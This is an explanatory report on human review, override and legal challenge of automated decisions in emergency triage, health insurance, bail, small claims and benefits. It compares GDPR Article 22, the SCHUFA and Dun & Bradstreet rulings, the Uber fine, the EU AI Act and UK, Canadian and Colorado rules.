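# Human review and override of automated decisions in healthcare triage and legal adjudication

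## Where machines decide in hospitals, insurers and courts

Hospitals, health insurers, courts and benefit agencies use software to sort people and settle routine requests. A program may rank emergency patients by urgency, approve payment for a scan, estimate whether a defendant will miss court, or issue an order in a small debt case. Human review means a person who can change the outcome examines the case before or after the outcome takes effect. Some people have a legal right to this review, while others get it only if a nurse or an official happens to look again.

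Two invented cases show how different those situations can be. A 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department with an aching jaw and normal vital signs. The triage nurse, who sorts arriving patients by urgency, enters his details, and the software recommends level 4 on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. She agrees and sends him to an area for minor complaints. If the ache comes from a heart attack, she or the next clinician who sees him can raise his level on the spot. He has no formal way to appeal the decision, so his best option is to tell someone that he feels worse.

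In the other case, a tenant sues for the return of her deposit in a court where a computer handles the simplest filings. She mistypes a year. The program compares two dates, calculates that the claim was filed too late and sends her an order rejecting it. A judge can set the order aside, but the tenant must first understand it, spot the mistake and object before the deadline. She may then wait months for her turn.

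The tenant has received an automated decision, which is an outcome for a person that a machine produces or largely determines. It is also a solely automated decision, because no human took any meaningful part in it, and legislators have limited many of the relevant rights to decisions of this kind. The case of the man with the aching jaw involved decision support, which is a recommendation or score that a human should weigh before deciding. The boundary is unclear in practice, because a nurse who accepts every recommendation lets the machine largely determine the outcome. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points to a different answer, a tendency known as automation bias.

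If the nurse changes the 4 to a 2, that is an override, in which a human replaces the machine's output with a different decision. If the tenant, or somebody acting for her, asks the court to reconsider, that is an appeal. A nurse can override the machine without the patient ever knowing, but an appeal starts only when the affected person or a representative acts.

### Rules, scores and language models

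The oldest systems apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance. The same facts always give the same result, so a mistake in a rule harms everyone the rule covers, rather than the one person usually harmed by a mistake in the data. These systems suit small claims and public benefits because the law in those areas already relies on dates, amounts and thresholds.

Statistical systems make estimates from past cases. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three American emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. It uses a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate three risks: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, or will need admission. If either of the first two risks passes a set threshold, the tool recommends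 triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short plain-language explanation and may choose a different one.

Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Many are calculated by adding points for factors such as pending charges and earlier failures to appear, and the total determines the defendant's risk band.

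In insurance, the statistical question is whether a treatment is medically necessary. It arises at prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before treatment as a condition of payment. One insurer described its vendor's model in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (2025), a report by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The model compares a new request with past requests that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary, and approves the request if that probability is high enough.

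Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, are mostly used for writing. American hospitals most often use them to draft notes from recorded consultations, a use that 73 percent of hospitals reported in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Thirty percent used AI to generate prior authorization requests, so software may now be used both to prepare a request and to review it for the insurer.

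Researchers have also tested language models on triage itself. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' urgency level for 76.1 percent of children, Grok 3 for 47.0 percent, and the nurses for 53.1 percent. Both models are now old, and this was a test rather than a deployment. The gap between the two models still matters, because a patient who knows only that a language model does the triage knows very little about how good the triage is.

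| Setting | What the machine produces | What follows if no human steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | An urgency level | The patient joins the matching queue or treatment area |
| Insurance review | An approval, or a referral to a reviewer | The insurer pays, or the request waits |
| Bail | A risk score | Nothing, until a judge or other officer decides |
| Small claims | An order to pay, or a rejected filing | The order stands once the time to object runs out |
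| Public benefits | A grant, a refusal, a reduction or a debt | The payment changes, or the agency starts to collect |

### How widely institutions use them

Figures on AI use in American health insurance are unusually detailed because sixteen states legally required large insurers to answer a survey. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) counted 84 percent of the 93 companies that responded by early 2025 as current users of AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' summary, gives 92 percent after adding companies that planned to use AI or explore it.

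Neither number is the share of insurers that let a machine decide, because the survey covered marketing and fraud detection as well as medical review. It also counted long-established statistical methods, such as generalized linear models, as AI. It left out software that only executes fixed rules, although such software can settle a case without a human.

Of the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of them had it in production. For denial, the figures were nine and four. The report's executive summary puts the share of companies using AI to deny requests at 12 percent, but that includes all nine; the four with a system in production are about 5 percent. Insurers without their own model may also rely on outside review firms that use AI. Thirty-four of the 76 contracted with such firms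 or were considering it, and 28 of those arrangements were already running.

Hospitals use AI about as widely as insurers do, and the overall figure again includes many uses other than decisions about patients. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 81 percent used some AI in 2025. Seventy percent used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their condition would change, 54 percent for clinical decision support and 41 percent to recommend treatments. Emergency triage was not among the sixteen uses listed in the survey.

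Evidence on triage is thin. Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 658 American emergency physicians between September 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 26 (4 percent) reported that AI was used for triage. But 58 percent were unsure whether their hospital used AI to run the emergency department, which may be more worrying, since physicians can't easily question a tool they don't know about. The respondents were volunteers and made up about 2 percent of their professional college, so the 4 percent is a rough estimate at best.

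Other evidence suggests that the use of AI in emergency departments is still small but growing. Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* reports that the Massachusetts health system is expanding a tool called KATE from a two-campus pilot, begun in 2023, to seven emergency departments. In Shanghai, nine pilot departments were using a common system by the summer of 2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*. An expert consensus paper, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, still places most AI tools in the specialty at the research, pilot or validation stage, though it describes deployment as accelerating.

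Courts have used risk scores for longer. *National Landscape*, part of a public database of pretrial tools, tracks their use in more than 1,000 US counties and finds them in at least one county of almost every state. A companion page, *Where are Risk Assessments Being Used?*, counts eleven entire states and 178 further counties that use a handful of common national tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment. Coverage is uneven within states. *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*, from the UNC School of Government, follows up on a 2023 survey in which eighteen of the state's 100 counties reported a tool. These figures count places, so they don't show how many defendants receive a score or how often judges follow it.

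Administrative adjudication, in which a public agency rather than a court decides on a person's entitlements or debts, is harder to measure. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri draws on a 2020 study that surveyed 142 US federal departments, agencies and subagencies for uses of AI and included case studies of bodies such as the Social Security Administration. Abiri interprets the study as showing that the same problems of documentation, explanation and oversight recur across very different agencies. A survey of agencies does not show how many claimants automated systems have turned down.

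### Where the human stands

A triage nurse or a bail judge sees the machine's advice and makes the decision, so a person considers every case, though perhaps only briefly. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that a triage decision takes three to five minutes, in which the nurse has to put together the complaint, the vital signs and the medical history.

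An insurer's physician who must sign a refusal before it goes out has a different job, which is to approve the machine's output before it takes effect. The errors this can prevent depend on which cases reach the physician. Several insurers told the NAIC that software may approve a request on its own but only a human may refuse one. Under that rule, wrong approvals go out without human review, which mostly costs the insurer money, while wrong refusals at least reach a person first.

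The judge who hears the tenant's objection becomes involved after the automated decision. An appeal judge may have more time and authority than a nurse or an insurer's physician, but sees only the cases that people bring, so a mistake that nobody recognises goes uncorrected. Institutions can also combine these arrangements. For example, one physician weighs a model's summary of a patient's file and signs the refusal, and another hears the appeal.

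With some tools, no professional checks the advice before the patient acts on it, so patients at home have to judge it themselves. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a German study of Ada, a phone app that asks about symptoms and advises how urgently to seek care. Among 378 emergency patients, the app rated 8.9 percent as less urgent than the department's standard triage protocol did.

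NAIC asked insurers to divide their algorithms between automation (no human intervention), augmentation (the model suggests an answer and a human decides) and support (the model supplies information without suggesting anything). Of 84 companies, 54 reported that none of their algorithms were automated, and another 21 put the share at 5 percent. The survey counted algorithms rather than decisions, so a model that approves a million requests counts no more than one that picks recipients for advertising, and the low figures don't show that few decisions are automated. One company called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether spelling software counted.

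### How sorting settles outcomes

A triage tool ranks patients and sends them to different parts of the building. It doesn't refuse anyone care, but its ranking and routing can be enough to decide what happens to them. In the departments that Levin and colleagues studied, staff see the most urgent patients at once. Patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to fast-track areas, where treatment is quick and may not involve a bed. Level 3 patients take the ordinary route and typically wait longest.

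After the tool arrived, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The median stay dropped from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute most of that drop to the tool after adjusting for other changes. Some of them work for the diagnostics company Danaher, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause. The drop is still plausible, because patients given a different level go to a different room, with different staff and a different wait. Most patients benefit from the fast track, but the next person to see the man with the aching jaw will expect a minor complaint.

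Something similar happens in insurance. A request that the software doesn't approve joins a queue rather than being denied, and a patient who needs the treatment soon is worse off for waiting. Staff also look hardest at the cases that the machine marks as serious, so a serious case wrongly marked as low priority can sit unnoticed until the patient gets worse. Because nobody has formally decided anything, the patient receives no letter, no reasons and no deadline for objecting.

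### Why hospitals and courts correct errors differently

Time explains most of the difference. Under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, delays care for conditions such as sepsis, stroke and heart attack, as Abdalhalim and colleagues note. The damage comes within minutes or hours, too fast for any tribunal, so correction has to come from a nurse who reassesses the patient, a relative who insists, or a physician who reads the chart. A complaint or lawsuit months later can bring compensation or a change of practice, but it cannot move the patient up the queue. Over-triage, the opposite error, harms other people because it uses up staff and adds to crowding. Patients further back in the queue have no decision of their own to contest and usually don't know that someone else's rating was wrong.

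Legal decisions come with more procedural protections. The person affected ordinarily gets notice, reasons, a chance to respond and a way to appeal to a higher authority. Abiri argues that these protections are part of why people accept an authority, and that even an accurate system seems arbitrary to the people subject to it if it omits them. Where individual outputs cannot be explained, he proposes substitutes: published principles for the whole system, short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to request a review. These procedures take time, and some of the delay serves a purpose, since a landlord must also have a chance to reply before a judge reopens a tenant's claim. But the delay can also keep a defendant in jail or a family without its benefit while the case continues.

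Health insurance decisions resemble court rulings in form, with written refusals and several levels of appeal, but, as in hospitals, delay can harm patients. In a class action filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients allege that UnitedHealthcare used a model with a 90 percent error rate to override their physicians and cut off care. The court has yet to rule on those allegations. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), the court let part of the case go ahead in February 2025. Patients must normally complete the Medicare appeals process before they can sue, but the judge waived that requirement because waiting could have done many of them irreparable harm.

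## When the law gives a person the right to a human

The Minnesota patients are suing over insurance contracts. No general federal law in the United States lets people demand that a human decide their case. The European Union has had such a rule since 2018, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. But Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so disputes tend to be about how much a human must contribute for a decision to fall outside it.

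### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold. An organisation must have made a decision about a person, it must have relied solely on automated processing, and the decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them about as seriously. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, such as their health or behaviour. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the example of software turning down an online loan application without any human intervention.

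When all three conditions hold, the organisation may not leave the decision to an automated system unless an exception applies. Automated decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards.

The exception an organisation relies on determines what the person can demand afterwards. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law provides the safeguards, and Article 22 doesn't list them. Suppose the tenant with the mistyped year had sued in an EU country whose law lets a computer reject late claims. That country's rules of court procedure would give her the right to see a judge and set the deadline for asking.

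Even where an exception applies, an organisation may not base a solely automated decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent is hard to rely on in emergency care, since some patients are unconscious and others are in no state to weigh a request. In practice, a hospital that wanted software to triage patients without human involvement would need such a law.

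In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22, which describes a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, is a prohibition that organisations must obey whether or not anyone complains. Some lawyers had taken the wording to mean that people had to object first. Under the ruling, people who don't know that a machine decided their case have the same protection as people who do, at least in principle.

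### When a score counts as the decision

The Court made that ruling in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only sent information to lenders, who made the decisions. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, she took the authority to court, and the German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice.

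The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman the information required for an automated decision, even though it knew how it had produced the score. The bank would owe her an answer but would generally be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has the information.

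The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also expressed serious doubts about the national law in question, but left the German court to decide whether that law authorised the scoring.

### Triage levels and risk scores under the same test

The man with the aching jaw could meet most of the conditions. A triage level may well be a decision in the Court's wide sense, and a long wait with an undetected heart attack affects him seriously. The remaining condition is that the nurse draws strongly on the software's level.

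A high rate of agreement doesn't settle this, because a nurse and a good triage tool will agree about most obvious cases even if she never looks at the screen. The informative cases are those where her own findings conflict with the software's. If she still follows the software nearly every time, she is in much the same position as the bank, except that she can question and examine the patient.

Winning the argument would do little for the patient, because an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request under Article 22 and he needs a reassessment within minutes. The hospital has more at stake, because if a court found that the software had made the decision, the rule on health data could make the whole system unlawful, not just open to challenge. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to ensure that the nurse has a real role in the decision, or at least appears to have one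 in their records.

Most pretrial risk scores in use are American, and EU law doesn't apply to them. Within the EU, a separate 2016 directive on personal data in law enforcement covers police and criminal courts. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling was about the GDPR, but the directive's wording is close enough that a court could apply the same reasoning.

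A judge who hears from both sides before setting bail seems to depend less on a score than a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a threshold. The SCHUFA argument would be much stronger if the score took effect before any hearing. For example, if a jail released everyone in the lowest risk band on arrest and held everyone else until a judge could see them in the morning, the score would determine who spent the night in jail.

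### What makes human involvement more than a formality

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. The person who oversees the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's output without any real influence on the result, their oversight is what the guidelines call a "token gesture", and the decision is still solely automated.

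The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023. The ride-hailing company Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that a specialist team had reviewed their cases. The court considered the team's part little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. A lower court had accepted the same team's review as sufficient.

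These criteria separate the roles in the previous examples fairly well. A triage nurse who examines the patient has competence, authority and information of her own. An insurer's physician who must sign a refusal has the competence and perhaps the authority, but isn't considering all the relevant data if the screen shows only the model's summary.

Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of disagreement. A low override rate could mean that the machine is accurate or that nobody is checking. To tell which, an investigator would have to look at what the reviewers saw, how long they spent, and what happened to those who disagreed with the machine.

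### The Uber fine

Uber is also the subject of the largest enforcement case on automated decisions so far. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically and telling drivers too little about it. Sterling first reported the fine for Reuters on 21 August 2026, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began in France, where a human rights association complained on behalf of 171 drivers. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and the regulator accepts that Uber has since stopped them.

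*Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains which of Uber's deactivations met the legal conditions. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They also met the condition of a serious effect, since a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from rides.

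Uber disputes part of this. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek report on the fine, describes behaviour that led to fraud suspensions, such as taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips with no intention of making them. Uber told the press that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also argued that its policies include human reviews and ways to contest a decision, and that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

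The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. It matters for the size of the fine, but not for whether Uber broke the rule, because Article 22 protects each person separately. The argument about human reviews is better, but it depends on when the reviews happened. A review after a suspension doesn't turn the suspension into a human decision. It could serve as a safeguard if an exception had allowed Uber to automate the suspension, but the regulator found that Uber had breached the prohibition.

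Uber has appealed, and the EDPB noted in October 2026 that no court had given a final ruling, so the amount of the fine may still change. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved. The case was also an easy one legally, because the regulator found no human involvement at all. It offers less guidance on a hospital or insurer that can name the person who signed off on a decision.

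### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products, setting duties for the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act lists many of those uses, including systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that help a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The list also covers systems for deciding on public benefits, systems for assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance, and some tools that estimate whether a person will offend or reoffend.

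A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption doesn't apply to any system that profiles people. A triage tool that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care evaluates that patient's health, so its maker would struggle to call it merely preparatory.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

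- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the hospital, court or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement. But Articles 14 and 26 create duties for organisations and don't give the affected person a right to a review. A patient who suspects that nobody is overseeing the triage software can complain to a public authority, but can't use Article 14 to make the hospital look at the case again.

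Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, are exempt. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions that a human made with a machine's help. It doesn't give the person a right to have the decision reversed, and anyone who wants that must find a right of appeal in another law.

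The two EU laws therefore protect different people. The tenant's claim failed because a program applied a fixed rule about dates. Article 22 covers automated processing of every kind, but the AI Act doesn't generally cover software that only executes rules written by people. The case of the man with the aching jaw probably falls outside Article 22 because a nurse considered it, but a statistical triage tool is a high-risk system under the AI Act.

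He would have to wait for that protection, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to begin in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities weren't ready. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted this part of the package on 29 June 2026.

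It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect a dispute about whether it applies yet.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new version of Article 22. The draft replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them in the three permitted situations. More importantly, it changed the contract exception so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. At present an organisation has to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work, and for many decisions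 the obvious alternative is to have an employee make them.

Supporters can argue that the draft only clarifies the existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that it moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would probably matter most to private insurers and lenders, which deal with people through contracts, and less to hospitals, because the separate rule on health data would still apply.

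The member states appear to have resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council had removed the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law describes the Council's amendments on pseudonymised data, scientific research, sensitive data in AI systems and the deadline for reporting data breaches, but mentions none to Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier deletion but doesn't prove that the Council kept it. The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and negotiations can't start until it does, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until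 the two institutions agree on a text.

### Britain, Canada and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Articles 22A to 22D, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, but they must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

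The old restriction survives for sensitive data, including health data, so the reform loosens the rules much less for automated triage than for automated lending. The UK text defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. That could bring some certainty, but it also lets a future government lower the standard without a new Act of Parliament.

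Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the federal government's instruction to its own departments. It covers systems that assist an official as well as systems that replace one. A department must assess each system's likely impact and assign it to one of four levels, ranging from brief, easily reversed effects to permanent ones. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision. The department must also tell people how they can challenge the result.

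The directive's duties depend mainly on how much harm a decision could do, which avoids much of the argument about whether a human was involved. But provinces run Canadian hospitals and most courts, so the directive would not normally cover a triage tool or a bail score. It is also an internal policy that creates no new appeal, so a person who loses a benefit has to use whatever appeal or court challenge already exists for that benefit.

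Colorado passed the first broad American law of this type in 2024. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about health care, insurance and government services. After an unfavourable decision, the person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if that was technically feasible. The organisation could refuse the appeal if appealing wasn't in the person's best interest, for example because delay might endanger someone's life.

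That right never took effect. Legislators first moved the start date from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new version covers technology that materially influences a decision, and it provides for meaningful human review of an adverse outcome where this is commercially reasonable. A business could interpret that last condition in its own favour. Both versions are aimed at businesses, so neither covers a court's own risk scores.

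| Law | Does it cover a decision that a human makes with a machine's help? | What the affected person can demand | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only if the human's part is a formality or the decision draws strongly on a score | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest, if the organisation relies on contract or consent | In force |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the listed uses | An explanation | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
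| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Only if the human's part isn't meaningful | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | In force |
| Canada's directive | Yes, in federal departments | Information about existing ways to challenge the decision | In force |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes, if the machine materially influences the decision | Human review where commercially reasonable | Starts in January 2027 |

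### How a nominal human can remove the right to a real one

Suppose a health insurer's software refuses claims automatically, with customers' explicit consent. Under Article 22, every customer can demand human intervention and contest the refusal. The insurer then hires someone to click "confirm" on 400 refusals a day, which leaves a little over a minute for each. If that click counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies, and customers lose their right to a reviewer who would read the file, even though the software still makes all the decisions.

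The same problem exists in UK law, where the safeguards also apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives organisations a reason to add the cheapest human reviewer who might pass the test. It also means that, to get help from another employee, the customer has to argue that the first one was not meaningfully involved.

Defenders of these laws can answer that the click doesn't count. The European guidelines and the UK definition both base the test on what the human contributed, and the Amsterdam court refused to accept a review team whose competence Uber hadn't shown. This is a good legal answer, but in practice the customer receives a letter with a name at the bottom and can't tell how long that person spent on the file. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate compliance, which shifts some of the burden, but somebody has to bring the case first. The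 French drivers complained in 2020, the fine came six years later, and Uber's appeal is still pending.

Under SCHUFA, a court can treat the software's score as the decision, even if an employee confirmed it, when the employee follows the score in nearly every case. But the customer would need to show how often employees depart from the score, and the insurer holds those figures.

Other laws also fill part of the gap. A benefit claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, and a defendant can ask a higher court to reconsider bail, whether or not a machine was involved. Losing Article 22 may therefore matter little for public decisions of this kind. It matters more for people who deal with private companies and can appeal only to the company itself.

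The limit also has a practical defence. Software now contributes to a very large share of official and commercial decisions, and a right to a second human in all of them would overload reviewers with trivial cases and delay urgent ones. That objection has force against reviewing every case, but it is much weaker against reviewing only serious decisions on request, because most people never ask. Colorado's new law comes closer to that design, since it applies when a machine materially influences a decision, even if a human made it. Businesses there will still argue about what counts as material influence, but a human's signature alone shouldn't be enough to prove there was none.

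## What a person needs in order to challenge a decision

A right to a human reviewer does little for someone who can't show the reviewer what went wrong. For example, a hypothetical 74-year-old woman is in a rehabilitation unit after breaking her hip. On her twelfth day, her insurer uses software to deny payment for any more time there. Her family are sure she can't manage at home yet, but the insurer has nearly all the information about how that decision was made.

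### From the refusal to an answer

The family first needs to know that software was involved, because a letter from the insurer looks much the same whether a person or software made the decision. They then need the reasons for the refusal, the data behind it, a chance to add their own evidence, and a person who has to reply and can change the result.

The GDPR covers each of these steps for solely automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions about them. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also lets them get a copy of their data, even if a human made the decision. Article 22 covers the last two steps if the organisation relies on a contract or consent.

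*contestability and law*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, traces the right to correct one's records to a committee that the US government convened in 1972, when large computer databases were new.

A challenge can fail at any step. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways this happens:

- the person gets no reasons;
- the person gets reasons but can't check them;
- the person has evidence but nobody to hear it;
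- an appeal exists, but without any standard for deciding it;
- the person wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was.

Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have focused on giving reasons and neglected the means to check them. Someone who is told "your risk score was 0.73" knows the result but can't tell whether it is correct.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

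The main European ruling on explaining automated decisions began with a phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had reached that result. The agency answered that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

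An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. It also included scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

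The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to explain even if its system was complex. If the score it sent her differed from the one behind the refusal, it had to explain the difference.

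The judges reasoned that the information is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand why they were refused. They also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. CK could still see only part of it. The ruling came more than five years after she first won in Austria, and a patient whose cover has already run out cannot wait that long.

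If a physician gave the hip patient's refusal real consideration, the ruling wouldn't entitle her to an explanation of the software's logic.

### Three ways a refusal can be wrong

Suppose the insurer's software estimates the probability that further inpatient care is medically necessary, and the insurer pays if the estimate is above 50 percent. The estimate is based on the patient's age, her diagnosis, how far she can walk and whether she lives alone. Her estimate is 35 percent. That result could be wrong for three reasons.

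**The data were wrong.** Her file records that she can walk 50 metres, but the therapist measured 5. With the correct figure, the same model gives 70 percent and the insurer pays.

**The data are correct, but the model's estimate is wrong.** She can walk 50 metres, as her record says. But 60 percent of patients with exactly her recorded details need more care, and the model estimates 35 percent because it was trained on very few people like her.

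**The inputs left out a relevant fact.** The patient's file correctly shows that she lives with her husband, which lowers the model's estimate. But he has advanced dementia and can't help her out of bed, and the model has no field for that.

Freiesleben, Meding and König put these differences into notation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). Write x for her true details and x̃ for the details on file. Let p be the true probability for people with given details, p̂ the model's estimate of it, and τ the threshold. The software pays if p̂(x̃) > τ, whereas the correct decision given her true details is to pay if p(x) > τ. The data error is a gap between x̃ and x, and the model error is a gap between p̂ and p. The husband's dementia is an extra fact e, which changes the correct decision if p(x, e) falls on the other side of the threshold from p(x).

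The patient can prove the first kind of error with the therapist's note, if somebody reruns the model. The second kind is much harder to prove, because nobody knows the true probability. Freiesleben and colleagues propose comparing the insurer's model with others that are just as good. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as random starting values, so the same process can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals.

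Suppose the insurer trains 100 models, and 70 would refuse her claim while 30 would pay it. Then 30 models are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if payment is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong in her case. The insurer could answer this only by giving a good reason to prefer the model it used.

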